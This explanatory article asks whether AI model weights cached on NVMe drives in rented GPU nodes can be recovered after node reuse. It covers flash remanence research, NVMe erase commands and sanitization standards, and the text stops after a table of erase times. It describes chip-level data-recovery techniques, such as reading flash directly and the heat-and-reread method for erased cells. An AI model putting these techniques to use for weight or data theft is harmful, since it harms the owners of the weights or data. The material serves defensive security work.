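# Do model weights cached on local NVMe drives survive when a node is reused?

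## Why are model weights on local drives, and when does a node change hands?

A weight cache is a copy of an AI model's weights on solid-state drives inside the server that runs the model. Operators keep one because a large model usually loads faster from a drive in the same machine than from storage elsewhere in the data center. Many developers keep their weights secret, so the copy becomes a security concern when the server or one of its drives passes to somebody else, because anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without the owner's permission.

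Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A weight file's size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Qwen-1.8B, a small language model whose 1.8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 3.6 GB. The largest models are several hundred times bigger.

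A node is one physical server. Nodes for large models have several GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's DGX B300 has eight GPUs, with 2.3 TB of GPU memory in total, and eight 3.84 TB data drives, which NVIDIA lists as "cache storage". These are NVMe drives, which are solid-state drives that the server accesses using the NVMe command set. They are "local" because they are inside the node, not across a network. For inference servers, which run trained models to answer requests, NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations sets a minimum of 1 TB of NVMe storage per processor socket.

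Many companies rent nodes instead of buying them. A rented machine that the customer can start and end is called an instance, and the customer is its tenant during the rental. Some instances are virtual machines. With bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole physical server, without the provider's virtualization layer on its main processor. If an instance uses all eight of a node's GPUs, none are left for other customers, so GPU tenants use the node one after another.

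### Why servers keep a local copy

Before a server can answer its first request, it has to load the model's weights into GPU memory. The permanent copy is usually on other machines, in an object store such as Amazon S3 or a shared file system, and expensive GPUs sit idle during the transfer. This delay is called a cold start, and it recurs whenever an operator adds servers to handle more traffic.

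*ServerlessLLM* (2024) calculated that downloading a 130 GB model takes at least 26 seconds over a fast network of 5 GB per second. Actual downloads can be far slower. AWS, which sells a weight-caching feature for its HyperPod clusters, reports in the launch post, *Reduce inference cold starts on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with model caching*, that fetching a 145 GB model from S3 takes more than 20 minutes and fetching one of over 600 GB takes more than 30 minutes. A server reads from local NVMe drives at about 7 GB per second, so it can read the 145 GB model in about 21 seconds.

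Those figures come from an announcement of a caching product, and they flatter the local drive. Other measurements show that poor software settings cause much of the delay. The table combines timings from AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS*, Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

| Model size | Route to GPU memory | Time | Source |
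|---|---|---|---|
| 203 GiB | From S3, default settings | 423 s | AWS |
| 203 GiB | From S3, tuned settings | 25 s | AWS |
| 200 GB | From S3 to local NVMe, then to GPU | about 45 s | AWS |
| 200 GB | From local NVMe, copy already there | about 20 s | AWS |
| 232.8 GiB | From Azure storage to local disk, then to GPU | 226 s | Microsoft |
| 232.8 GiB | From Azure storage straight to GPU | 37 s | Microsoft |
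| 554 GiB | From a shared file system, default settings | 76 min | NVIDIA |
| 554 GiB | From a shared file system, tuned | 5.3 min | NVIDIA |

The default loader in NVIDIA's case read the files in small pieces, largely one after another, and left most of the storage bandwidth unused. Large parallel reads removed most of the delay, and spreading each file over several storage volumes removed more. Once AWS had tuned its own loader, having a copy already on the local drive saved only about five seconds when loading a 200 GB model. AWS's engineers therefore recommend streaming weights from S3 directly into GPU memory rather than preloading them onto NVMe drives, even though AWS also sells the HyperPod feature that preloads them.

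Published estimates of the share of a cold start spent loading weights range from about 5% to 95%, mostly because they include different steps. In *PipeBoost* (2025), loading from a local NVMe drive took 95.2% of the time on average, but that total covered only loading and processing the prompt for the first token. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) puts loading at 5–11% of a cold start. The share also depends on model size. AWS measured 29 seconds of loading and 53 seconds of compilation for a 64 GiB model, and 423 seconds of loading and 34 seconds of compilation for a 203 GiB model before tuning. Compilation time hardly depends on the number of parameters, whereas Kabakibo and colleagues found that loading time grows in proportion to model size. Local caching therefore helps most with very large models.

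Streaming leaves no weight file on the drive, but according to Microsoft, many conventional deployments first download the weights to local disk and then read them into the GPU. A copy can therefore exist even where nobody set out to build a cache. Other operators copy the weights deliberately. AWS's *Preloading models to high-speed local storage to accelerate LLM startup* describes a customer whose servers run 32 copy operations at once to move a model onto local NVMe before the serving program starts. According to the same article, modern models often exceed 900 GB.

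HyperPod automates this by downloading the weights to every eligible node in advance, and each node keeps its own full copy.

Storage services also make copies. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, installs a caching program on every node of a customer's cluster. According to CoreWeave's *Local Object Transport Accelerator (LOTA)*, the program by default stores whatever a client fetches through it on the local disks of one or more nodes, and each node contributes 1 TiB. Because the program picks the nodes, parts of a weight file can end up on a machine that never ran the model, though still within the same customer's cluster.

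Cloud companies designed local drives for data that a customer can tolerate losing. Google Cloud's *Local SSD storage for virtual machine instances* recommends them for "transient, low value data". A weight cache fits only part of that description. The owner can always download the weights again in a few minutes, but they might be very valuable to a stranger who obtained them.

### An example node

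According to Nebius' *Using local SSD disks on Compute virtual machines*, the provider rents out a virtual machine with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs and six local NVMe drives of 3.84 TB each, or 23 TB in all. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 TB, about 4% of the drive space, and would fit in the GPUs' combined 2.3 TB of memory. Kimi-K2.7-Code, the 554 GiB model in NVIDIA's test, also has a trillion parameters but stores them at about half a byte each.

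The example model loads from the local drives in just under two and a half minutes at 7 GB per second. Loading it from a network volume at 1 GiB per second, the speed AWS gives for its own network volumes, would take more than 15 minutes.

Suppose also that the node stripes its data evenly, meaning that software cuts each file into small pieces and spreads them across the six drives in turn. Each drive then holds about 167 GB of weights, a sixth of the model. Nebius lets customers combine the drives into one logical volume, and AWS does so on HyperPod nodes at boot, but a combined volume doesn't have to be striped. If the software instead fills one drive before starting the next, the whole model fits on a single 3.84 TB drive, with room for two more copies. The share of the model a thief could get from one stolen drive therefore depends on whether the volume is striped.

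### Six events that people call "reuse"

"The node was reused" can refer to any of several events, and the cache fares differently in each.

1. In a process restart, the serving program stops and starts again on the same node. The cache stays where it is, which is the reason for having one. HyperPod's cached weights remain available across such restarts.
2. In a reboot, the operating system restarts while the tenant keeps the instance. Nebius expects data on the local drives to persist, and Google Cloud preserves it too.
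3. When an instance stops or terminates, the tenant gives up the machine, or the provider takes it back. At Nebius the local data is then lost to the tenant. Google Cloud also discards it in many cases, but has a preview option that keeps it when a customer stops or suspends an instance. The tenant does not always choose the moment: AWS's *Deploy models from local NVMe storage using kubectl* warns that local data disappears when a node is replaced, for example after a hardware failure or when the provider reclaims a cheap "spot" instance.
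4. In a reassignment, the provider gives the node to another tenant. Nebius states that it sanitizes the released drives and runs additional checks before anyone else uses them.
5. In a drive replacement, a technician pulls a failed drive and inserts a new one, a routine task for which NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* has a chapter. In the example, 167 GB of weights leave the node while the other five drives keep running.
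6. When the whole server goes back, at the end of a lease or on resale, all six drives leave the building together, and with them every slice of the model.

After a process restart or a reboot, the same tenant still has the node, and everyone wants the cache to survive. The risk begins at termination, when the tenant loses control of the drives and the provider may take some time to clean them. Reassignment, replacement and return each give new people access to the drives.

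A tenant can also remove the cache while still holding the node. When a customer deletes a HyperPod deployment, the software deletes the cached weight files from the nodes, according to AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching*. Deleting a file from a flash drive does not necessarily erase its contents, because of how these drives manage their memory.

In cloud documentation, "lost" means that customers will not get their data back and should keep another copy. It does not necessarily mean that the data has gone from the flash chips. The former tenant could not tell whether the provider had erased the drive thoroughly or had made it look blank to the next instance while the old contents were still physically present.

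### What may remain, and who could read it

Such leftover data is called data remanence. *The Rainbow Books*, a series of computer-security guides from the US National Computer Security Center, define it as the physical trace that remains after data has been in some way erased. The remedy is sanitization, which makes the data on a device infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. The definition includes the level of effort because a method that prevents a curious customer from recovering data may not stop a laboratory.

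When a model runs, its weights also pass through GPU memory and the server's main memory, and they can leave traces there. Those traces need different remedies because both memories lose their contents soon after the power goes off, while flash drives are built to keep theirs. The question of cached weights concerns only the drives.

Three kinds of reader might be interested in what a drive still holds. The most likely is the next tenant, who can send ordinary read commands to every address on the drive without needing the previous tenant's file system. The next tenant gets only what the drive returns through its normal interface, so if the drive returns zeros for an address, they learn nothing about what the underlying flash contains.

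Someone with administrative or firmware access may be able to copy weights while the tenant is still using the node, without waiting for data left on the drives. This could be an employee of the provider, or an intruder who has taken over the host system or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control a server remotely. CoreWeave encrypts the data in its node caches but warns that node administrators can access the decrypted data. Sanitizing the drives afterwards doesn't protect weights that have already been copied.

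The last reader is a laboratory that takes the drive apart and reads the flash chips directly. This requires skill, equipment and physical possession of the drive. An ordinary change of tenant does not create that opportunity, but returning a server or sending a failed drive back to the supplier does. If the laboratory cannot get the key, encryption on the drive can leave it with only ciphertext.

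The standard vocabulary for defending against these readers comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current guidance is by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. It has three methods:

- Clear protects against recovery through the drive's normal interface.
- Purge protects against recovery in a laboratory and leaves the drive usable.
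- Destroy ruins the drive physically, so that nobody can recover the data or use the device again.

A provider that wants to rent out the same node again has only two practical options, Clear and Purge. Clear is meant to prevent the kinds of data recovery the next tenant could attempt. A drive that leaves the building needs Purge or Destroy if the owner of the weights is worried that a laboratory could recover them.

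## Why does an SSD keep data after deletion or overwriting?

When software deletes a file, it changes the records of where the file is and leaves the contents alone. Removing the contents from flash memory takes a separate operation, an erase, which is slow, wears out the flash and works only on large groups of pages at once. Drives therefore delay erasing until they need the space. Overwriting a file also leaves the old data in place, because the drive writes the new version somewhere else.

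### Pages and blocks

A flash cell is a transistor with a layer that holds electric charge even without power. Charge in that layer raises the cell's threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor switches on. To read the cell, the chip applies a reference voltage and checks whether current flows. In the simplest arrangement, each cell stores one bit, which is 1 if the cell is uncharged and 0 if it is charged. Denser flash uses four, eight or sixteen levels of charge to store two, three or four bits per cell.

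Flash chips read and write data in pages, typically of about 16 kB. Writing can only add charge, so it can turn a 1 into a 0 but not a 0 into a 1. Restoring the 1s requires an erase, which removes the charge from a whole block of pages. *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018) explains that a chip can't erase one page alone because the erase voltage goes to the silicon under the cells, which all the cells in a block share.

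*Evanesco* (Kim, Park et al., 2020), a proposal for secure deletion on flash drives, gives typical figures. A block in its model has 576 pages of 16 KiB each, or about 9.4 MB. Reading a page takes 80 microseconds, writing one takes 700, and erasing a block takes 3,500.

SSDs don't update data in place. To replace one page in a full block, the drive would first have to copy the other 575 pages elsewhere and erase the block. At those speeds, copying the pages one at a time takes about 0.45 seconds, while writing the new version to an empty page takes less than a millisecond. Erasing also wears out the drive, since flash with three bits per cell tolerates only about 1,000 cycles of writing and erasing, according to Kim and colleagues.

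### How the drive manages its flash

The host, meaning the server and its software, refers to data by logical address. Firmware in the drive, called the flash translation layer, keeps a table that links each logical address to a physical page. When the host overwrites address 0, whose data is on page 0, the firmware writes the new data to a free page, say page 3, and links address 0 to page 3 in the table. It then marks page 0 as invalid. The old data is still on page 0, but no logical address links to it, so ordinary read commands can't reach it.

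When free pages run low, the firmware starts garbage collection. It picks a block with many invalid pages, copies any valid pages to another block, and erases the original block. The old data stays in the invalid pages until that erase. The host can't use standard read and write commands to choose which block the drive erases or when.

Delaying the erasure of a block has two benefits. First, more of its pages become invalid over time, so the firmware has fewer to copy before erasing it. Second, data in modern flash is more error-prone if the block sat empty for a long time before the drive wrote to it. Kim and colleagues measured up to 30% more errors, and recommend erasing a block just before refilling it. Even after garbage collection has copied a block's valid pages elsewhere, the originals can therefore stay there for some time.

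Wear leveling creates more copies. The firmware moves data between blocks to spread wear evenly, including data the host has not touched for months, and each move leaves an old copy in the original block until that block is erased.

Garbage collection needs empty blocks to copy into, so manufacturers put more flash in a drive than the host can address, which is called over-provisioning. Some of the extra flash also replaces blocks that wear out. When a block produces too many errors, the firmware retires it and stops writing to it. The data it last held may stay there permanently, because overwriting the drive no longer reaches that block.

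### One weight file, from writing to overwriting

In the example node, each of the six drives holds 167 GB of a 1 TB model. The table shows what happens to one drive's share if the drive doesn't encrypt its data.

| Step | What the host reads | What the chips hold |
|---|---|---|
| Write the file | The weights | The weights, perhaps with extra copies of some pages |
| Delete the file | No file, but the old addresses still return the weights | The same as before |
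| Deallocate the addresses | Typically zeros | The weights, in pages marked invalid |
| Overwrite the addresses instead | The new data | The new data and the old weights |
| Garbage collection reaches the old blocks | No change | Erased blocks where the weights were |

An SSD can hold stale copies even of files that are written once and never changed, as weight files are. Kim and colleagues ran workloads from a phone, a mail server and a database on an emulated 16 GiB drive and counted the stale pages belonging to each file. Among files whose existing contents never changed, the phone and mail workloads left on average roughly one stale page for every four or five live ones, and at worst 1.5 stale pages per live page. All of these copies came from garbage collection, which ran often because the emulated drive was small and at least three-quarters full. A weight cache that takes up 4% of a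 large drive probably leaves fewer stale copies.

If files are only deleted and the node goes to another tenant without further cleaning, that tenant can read the data at the old addresses. The drive also treats the pages as valid, so garbage collection preserves the data by copying it to new blocks.

Deallocate, known as TRIM on older drives, breaks the link between the addresses and the pages so that the drive doesn't have to copy unwanted data. This usually stops the next tenant from reading the weights, but somebody who reads the chips directly can still find them. Wei, Grupp and colleagues noted in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that TRIM has no reliable effect on data security.

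How long old pages survive depends more on how much the host writes than on elapsed time. In the database workload, files that the host kept updating had stale pages on the drive while the host wrote 3.5 times the drive's capacity. On the example node, a new tenant who caches another model of the same size writes only 167 GB to each drive, which has over 3.6 TB of other space. If the provider hasn't erased the drives, the new model may not displace the old one at all. Some firmware also collects garbage while the drive is idle, which could erase the old weights sooner.

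### How much an overwrite can miss

Suppose that each 3.84 TB drive contains 4.1 TB of flash, about 7% more than the host can address. Wei and colleagues found 6% to 25% extra flash in the drives they tested. The host then can't address 0.26 TB on each drive, or 1.56 TB across the six drives, which is more than the whole 1 TB model. The total would be 1.38 TB with 6% extra flash and 5.76 TB with 25%.

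The firmware moves blocks in and out of use, so the extra flash isn't a fixed region of the drive. After the host overwrites every address once, the new data has missed 0.26 TB of each drive's flash, which could be any part of it. Each drive's share of the weights is smaller than that, so in the worst case the whole model survives a complete overwrite of all six drives.

That worst case is unlikely. Some of the extra flash holds the drive's own tables or is already empty. Garbage collection also usually starts with blocks that have few valid pages, and deallocating a large weight file leaves thousands of blocks with none, so the drive will probably erase those early in the overwrite. But the host cannot check that it did.

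### The 2011 tests

To check whether data survived sanitization, Wei and colleagues filled each drive with "fingerprints", 88-byte patterns that each included a checksum and identified the write that produced them. They tried to sanitize the drive, then took it apart and read the flash chips directly, bypassing the drive's firmware. Their reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and require only moderate skill.

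In one experiment, researchers wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them in its chips.

Wei and colleagues then tried overwriting single files with 13 published protocols, some of them government standards, and none worked reliably. They report that between 4% and 75% of the files' contents remained on SATA SSDs, the ordinary internal drives of the time. Those figures match the worst run of each protocol, and the best runs left as little as 0.01%. More data may have remained than they measured, because they tested several protocols on the same drive and a later one could overwrite what an earlier one had missed.

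Overwriting the free space was even less effective. The researchers filled a drive with files, deleted the small ones, and overwrote the free space 100 times. On the SSD, 79% to 87% of the deleted data remained. A careful tenant might do something similar with a weight cache, deleting it and then filling the free space with junk.

Overwriting the entire drive twice usually erased the data, but one drive still held about 1% of its data, or 1 GB, after twenty passes. On a 3.84 TB drive, 1% would be 38 GB. On another drive, a commercial four-pass program left a single fingerprint when the original data had been written in random order. Wei and colleagues judged the results for overwriting "poor".

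The drives' own erase commands did better when they worked. Eight of the twelve drives reported that they supported a command to erase everything. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't verify the result. Of the other seven:

- Four carried out the command reliably.
- Two erased everything only if the firmware had recently been reset. Otherwise they erased just the first address, though they did report that the command had failed.
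- One reported success while all its data remained intact. The researchers could still open its file system.

The last result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a provider's erase logs, because a log would have recorded a successful erase. A drive's report of success therefore does not prove that the data was erased. Twelve drives are too few to estimate how common such faults were in 2011, let alone today.

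Wei and colleagues also tried a degausser, a strong magnet that ruins hard drives, on seven flash chips. All the data survived, because flash doesn't store data magnetically.

### What has changed since 2011

The drives in GPU nodes use NVMe commands instead of the ATA commands that Wei and colleagues tested, so the failure counts from that study don't apply to them. But current drives still write to new pages and erase whole blocks later, as the tested drives did.

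Blocks have also grown, from about 1 MB for the larger ones in the 2011 study to 9.4 MB in the model Kim and colleagues used. In the doctoral dissertation *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* (Colorado State University), Buddhanoy (2026) calls this growth the "big block problem" because the more pages a block has, the more valid data the drive must copy before erasing it. This extra copying is another reason for firmware to delay erasing a block.

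More drives now encrypt everything they write. This protects the weights as long as the key stays secret, but it makes an erase harder to check, because leftover ciphertext looks like random data. In *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, Wei and Swanson describe a later test on storage modules for the US Coast Guard. The researchers wrote fingerprints to the modules, then looked for what was left after the Coast Guard sanitized them. The flash was 99% erased, but the last 1% contained patterns that could have been an encrypted version of the fingerprints. The manufacturer's engineers had to produce a report to identify the patterns as metadata and firmware, and a customer with thousands of drives can't ask for a report on each one.

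Wei and Swanson proposed a procedure called SAFE to make erasure easier to check. The drive first destroys its encryption key, which takes milliseconds, and erases every block, which takes minutes. It then stops before writing any new metadata, so an inspector who opens the drive should find it blank.

Many drives also scramble data before storing it, which can look like encryption. A scrambler combines the data with a fixed pseudo-random pattern to break up long runs of identical bits, which cause errors in flash. Buddhanoy, Rahman and colleagues, in *Descrambling the Scrambler* (2026), extracted these patterns from unmodified commercial chips. The patterns were the same in every chip with the same part number, so an attacker could buy an identical chip and extract them from it. Scrambling would have made the 2011 fingerprints harder to spot, but it doesn't protect weights.

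Most of the newer evidence about whole drives concerns how people handle them. Buddhanoy cites a report by the data-erasure company Blancco, which found recoverable data on 42% of used SSDs sold on eBay as "sanitized". That figure doesn't distinguish drives with faulty erase commands from drives whose sellers only deleted the files. The newer experiments in this section used individual flash chips or emulated drives. None repeated the 2011 test on current data-center NVMe drives, so they don't show how often erase commands fail on those drives.

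### Attempts to delete data immediately

A drive could erase a block as soon as any page in it becomes invalid, but it would be too slow to be practical. Kim and colleagues emulated such a drive, and it reached less than 4% of normal performance.

Wei and colleagues proposed "scrubbing" instead. Writing can turn 1s into 0s without an erase, so the firmware can write 0s over an old page and leave the rest of the block unchanged. This worked well on flash with one bit per cell, but flash with two bits per cell stores parts of two different pages in the same cells, so scrubbing one page corrupted the other.

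Scrubbing also leaves traces. In *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage*, Hasan and Ray (2020) stored a picture of Einstein on a one-bit-per-cell chip, heated the chip for three hours to simulate aging, and then scrubbed the pages so that every cell read as 0. The cells that had originally been 0 had lost some charge during the aging, while those that scrubbing had just changed from 1 to 0 were fully charged. When Hasan and Ray started an erase and interrupted it partway, the cells with less charge flipped to 1 first, and the picture reappeared as a negative. Data was easier to recover the longer it had been stored before scrubbing, so weights cached for months would be a good target for this attack.

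Raquibuzzaman, Buddhanoy and colleagues developed a way to sanitize one page without harming valid data in another page that shares its cells, and tested it on commercial chips (*Instant Data Sanitization on Multi-Level-Cell NAND Flash Memory*, 2022).

Evanesco leaves the data in place and blocks access to it. Kim and colleagues proposed two new flash chip commands, one to lock a page and one to lock a block. Once the firmware locks a page, the chip returns only 0s for that page, even to someone who removes the chip and reads it directly. There is no unlock command. Only erasing the block removes the lock, and that should erase the data too.

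Each page's lock uses nine spare cells that flash chips already have. The chip takes a majority vote among them, so a few failing cells can't unlock the page. Kim and colleagues tested the design on 160 chips and found that locking didn't damage neighboring data. Locking took 100 microseconds for a page and 300 for a block. Their emulated drive kept 94.5% of normal performance, compared with 34% for a drive that used scrubbing.

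A drive like this would greatly shorten the time that deleted weights stay readable in a laboratory. But the locks need new circuits in the flash chips, so operators can't add them with a software update. The protection also depends on the eventual erase removing the data completely.

### What an erase leaves behind

An erased cell can still hold some charge, as long as it is low enough to read as a 1. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) describes evidence that this leftover charge can distinguish cells that once held data, even after a hundred erases. A powerful microscope is one way to see such differences. Kim and colleagues considered this very difficult with modern flash, which stacks its cells in dozens of layers, and knew of no successful demonstration.

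Buddhanoy found a way to do it without a microscope. The experiments used bare chips and standard chip commands, in these steps:

1. Store a picture in one page, and heat the chip to simulate long storage. Half an hour at 120°C stands in for about nine months at room temperature.
2. Erase the block, so that every cell reads as 1.
3. Write 0s to the whole page, so that every cell reads as 0.
4. Heat the chip again. Cells that originally held a 1 now lose charge faster than cells that held a 0.
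5. Read the page repeatedly at different reference voltages, until the two groups separate as well as possible.

The cause depends on the type of flash memory. In one common type, positive charges drift sideways during storage and collect between cells, where an erase doesn't remove them. In the other, charged cells recover from some of their wear during storage but empty cells don't, and this difference remains after an erase.

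On chips storing one bit per cell, Buddhanoy recovered between about 62% and 80% of the bits correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. With two bits per cell, the method recovered about 65% of one of the two pages that share the cells. The heat only speeds up a process that also happens at room temperature. After four days of storage at 25°C, Buddhanoy recovered about 70% of a picture, while a page of all 0s would have matched 54% of it.

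Recovery at these rates is accurate enough to recognize a face, but it would produce a poor copy of a model. If each weight takes up one byte and bit errors are independent, only about 17% of the weights would be exactly right with 80% of the bits correct, and about 3% with 65% correct. Large drives generally store several bits per cell, so the lower rate is the better guide to what an attacker could recover from them.

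The attacker would also need the physical chips and unencrypted data, and would have to act before much new data was written to the same blocks. On worn chips of the second type, the method recovered about 65% after an erase alone. This fell to 61% after one round of writing random data and erasing again, and to 56% after three rounds, when the picture was no longer visible. Writing the exact inverse of the old data took only one or two rounds. The owner of a weight cache could easily compute the inverse from the original file, but can't ensure that it is written to the same cells, because the flash translation layer chooses the physical pages.

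## What do the NVMe erase commands reach?

Only the Sanitize command is defined to cover all the flash on an NVMe drive that can hold user data, including spare flash that the host can't address. Deallocate and Write Zeroes act on addresses and can leave the old data in the chips. How much Format NVM erases depends on a secure-erase setting, which is off by default in the usual Linux tool.

NVM Express (2024), the industry group behind the standard, defines the Format NVM and Sanitize commands in its *Base Specification*. Some commands apply to a namespace, a portion of the drive that the host treats as a separate disk. Many drives have only one namespace.

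| Command | What it covers | Part of the drive | If power fails midway | What successful completion means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deallocate | Chosen addresses, though the drive may skip them | Part of one namespace | Host should repeat it | The drive received the request |
| Write Zeroes | Chosen addresses | Part of one namespace | Host should repeat it | The addresses read as zeros |
| Format NVM, no secure erase | The namespace's addresses | One namespace or all | Host should repeat it | The drive no longer returns the old data |
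| Format NVM, secure erase | All user data, including cached and deallocated data | One namespace or all | Host should repeat it | The erase has finished |
| Sanitize | All storage that can hold user data | Whole drive | Drive resumes by itself | The erase has started |

### Deallocate and Write Zeroes

Deallocated addresses usually return zeros, but the host can't count on it. The *NVM Command Set Specification* (NVM Express, 2024) makes the deallocate command advisory, so a drive that does nothing still complies. Any address that the drive doesn't deallocate keeps its old data, and the next tenant can read it.

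A drive can also carry out only part of the request. A command can list up to 256 ranges of addresses, and drives may limit how many addresses they process. In the specification's example, a command lists 1,024 addresses and then another 512, but the drive has a limit of 1,048. The drive processes the first 1,024 and 24 of the next 512, and ignores the other 488. Some drives reject a command that exceeds their limits, while others accept it without reporting an error.

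Once the drive has deallocated an address, reads normally return all zeros or all ones, depending on the drive model. The value stays the same until the host writes to that address again. Software can configure the drive to return an error instead.

Write Zeroes sets a range of addresses to zero without the host sending the zeros. The drive may do this by deallocating the addresses, which can leave the old flash pages unchanged.

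### Format NVM

Format NVM prepares a namespace for use, for example by changing the size of its addressable units. After a successful format, the drive must not return any data that was in the namespace before. It can meet that requirement without erasing the flash. An operator who wants an erase has to choose one of the secure-erase settings:

- Setting 0 requests no secure erase.
- Setting 1, User Data Erase, erases all user data.
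- Setting 2, Cryptographic Erase, deletes the key that encrypted the data.

Arch Linux's *nvme-format* manual page gives 0 as the default setting, so an operator who runs the command without specifying one gets a quick format.

Settings 1 and 2 apply to user data wherever the drive keeps it, including in caches and deallocated areas. But under setting 1, if all the affected data is encrypted, the drive may delete the key instead of erasing the flash, which leaves the encrypted weights in the chips.

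The scope of the erase also varies by drive model. On some, a secure erase always covers every namespace, even if the operator specifies only one. On others, a request to erase all namespaces covers only those attached to the controller, the part of the drive that receives the host's commands, so a detached namespace keeps its data. If no namespace is attached, the command erases nothing but still completes without an error. An erase script that relies on Format NVM should therefore check for detached namespaces first.

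### Sanitize

Sanitize arrived later than Format NVM. NVM Express' *Changes in NVMe Revision 1.3* lists it as a new, optional command, equivalent to the one that SATA and SAS drives already had. A drive that supports it must offer at least one of three operations:

- Block erase uses the flash's own erase method on every location that may hold user data.
- Overwrite writes a pattern to all of those locations, one or more times.
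- Crypto erase changes the media encryption keys, which encrypt the data written to the drive. It helps only if the drive encrypted the weights in the first place.

The drive's firmware performs a Sanitize overwrite, so the overwrite can reach physical locations that the host can't address, unlike the host overwrites that Wei and colleagues tested in 2011. All three Sanitize operations also cover caches and deallocated areas. They don't erase areas that hold no user data, such as boot partitions, which store startup code.

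Drive models differ in which erase operations they support. A user's entry in a forum thread, *List of NVMe Drives' Format/Sanitize Support*, lists the WD_BLACK SN770, a consumer drive, as supporting block erase but neither of the other two operations. A provider with several drive models may therefore need a different procedure for each.

Erasing the whole drive suits the example node, where one tenant has all six drives. It's a problem when several virtual machines share a drive, each with its own namespace, because everyone's data would have to be erased when one customer leaves. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, described work on sanitizing one namespace while the others stay in use. NVM Express (2025) has since added this feature to the standard, but only for crypto erase, which changes just that namespace's key. Erasing whole blocks could destroy other customers' data, because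 data from different namespaces can be mixed together in the flash.

### Interruptions and failed erases

A Sanitize operation can't be canceled. If a reset or power failure interrupts it, the drive resumes the operation afterward. Geldman and Hatfield, engineers at Kioxia and Seagate, note that the drive returns errors for reads and writes until it has finished. Cutting the power therefore doesn't give anyone access to a half-erased drive through its normal interface. The specification's section on Format NVM contains no such rule, so an operator should run the format again if the power fails during it.

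Sanitize runs in the background, and the drive reports "successful completion" of the command as soon as the operation starts. A script that takes this message as proof of erasure could release the node before the drive is erased. The Sanitize Status log, which survives restarts, records whether the latest operation is in progress, succeeded or failed.

A drive may also reject a Sanitize command, for instance because a namespace is write-protected or a firmware update is waiting for a restart. It then changes no data and doesn't update the log, which still shows the result of the previous operation. If a provider sanitized a drive in March, a tenant cached weights on it in April, and the drive rejected a second Sanitize command in May, the log would still show the successful result from March.

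The log's Global Data Erased bit helps catch this mistake. It is 1 only if the host has written no user data since the last successful sanitize, or since manufacture if the drive has never been sanitized. Writing the tenant's weights in April would have changed it to 0. A reliable script therefore checks the command's own result, waits until the log shows success, and then reads this bit before anything else writes to the drive.

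A drive's behavior after a failed Sanitize depends on the mode the operator chose when starting it. In restricted mode, the drive rejects ordinary reads and writes until another restricted Sanitize succeeds. In unrestricted mode, the operator can take the drive out of its failure state and return it to service, possibly with old data still on it. Arch Linux's *nvme-sanitize* manual page lists unrestricted mode as an option the operator has to select. Restricted mode is safer for weights, but a drive that never completes the operation becomes unusable. Suhler notes that an organization may then require the drive's physical destruction.

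Sanitize may still work on a worn-out drive. Some drives switch to read-only mode when they detect serious problems, which prevents an ordinary overwrite, but the specification requires them to attempt a Sanitize operation anyway.

### Which commands count as a Purge?

IEEE 2883 is a standard that specifies which techniques qualify as Clear, Purge or Destruct, its term for NIST's Destroy. Its editor, Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, sorts the techniques for drives that will be used again as follows:

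- Clear includes "simple overwrite", which acts only on logical addresses. This group contains ordinary writes, Format NVM and Dataset Management, the command that carries a Deallocate request.
- Purge includes the block-erase, overwrite and crypto-erase operations of Sanitize.

A Purge must make data unrecoverable even with laboratory techniques, so it has to cover places that used to hold data or could hold it, such as spare flash and areas the drive retired because of errors. A discard, the operating system's term for deallocating addresses it no longer needs, only has to change the drive's address table. A quick format only has to stop the drive from returning the old data. After either one, someone who removes the flash chips and reads them directly may find the weights intact.

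Hatfield classifies Deallocate inconsistently, listing it both under simple overwrite and among things that are not sanitization at all. The second classification makes more sense because a drive doesn't have to carry out the request, and if it doesn't, even the next tenant can read the data.

Format NVM with a secure-erase setting is harder to classify. NVM Express defines that erase as covering all user data regardless of location, which seems to make it a Purge, but Hatfield lists Format NVM under simple overwrite and makes no exception for secure erase. Sanitize avoids this ambiguity and also resumes after a power failure.

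A successful Sanitize might still leave some data in the chips. If the drive can't alter part of the user data, for example because a flash block is too damaged to erase, NVM Express allows it to report success as long as it makes that data permanently inaccessible through all its interfaces. This prevents the next tenant from reading the data, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from reading the damaged block directly.

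The amount at risk is probably small. A 9.4 MB block, the size in Kim and colleagues' model, could hold about 0.006% of one drive's 167 GB share of the weights, and a hundred such blocks about 0.6%. Crypto erase would protect these blocks too, if the drive had encrypted their contents and no copy of the old key survived. An operator worried about laboratory recovery can therefore run a crypto erase as well as a block erase, if the drive supports both.

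### How long does an erase take?

If the host can write to each of the example node's 3.84 TB drives at 5 GB per second, one full overwrite of a drive takes 768 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Overwriting all six drives at once takes the same time if the server can supply 30 GB per second in total. Overwriting them one after another would take about 77 minutes.

Erase commands can be much faster than overwriting because the host doesn't have to send any data. *Erasing an SSD is Easy and Fast!* (Tanguy, 2016), a presentation from the drive manufacturer Micron, gives times of about two seconds for a crypto erase of a 1 TB SSD and about one minute for a block erase.

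| Method | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto erase | 2 seconds | Tanguy, 1 TB drive |
| Block erase | 1 minute | Tanguy, 1 TB drive |
| One overwrite by the host | 13 minutes | 3.84 TB at 5 GB/s |
| Sanitize overwrite, one pass | 14 minutes | 4.1 TB at 5 GB/s |
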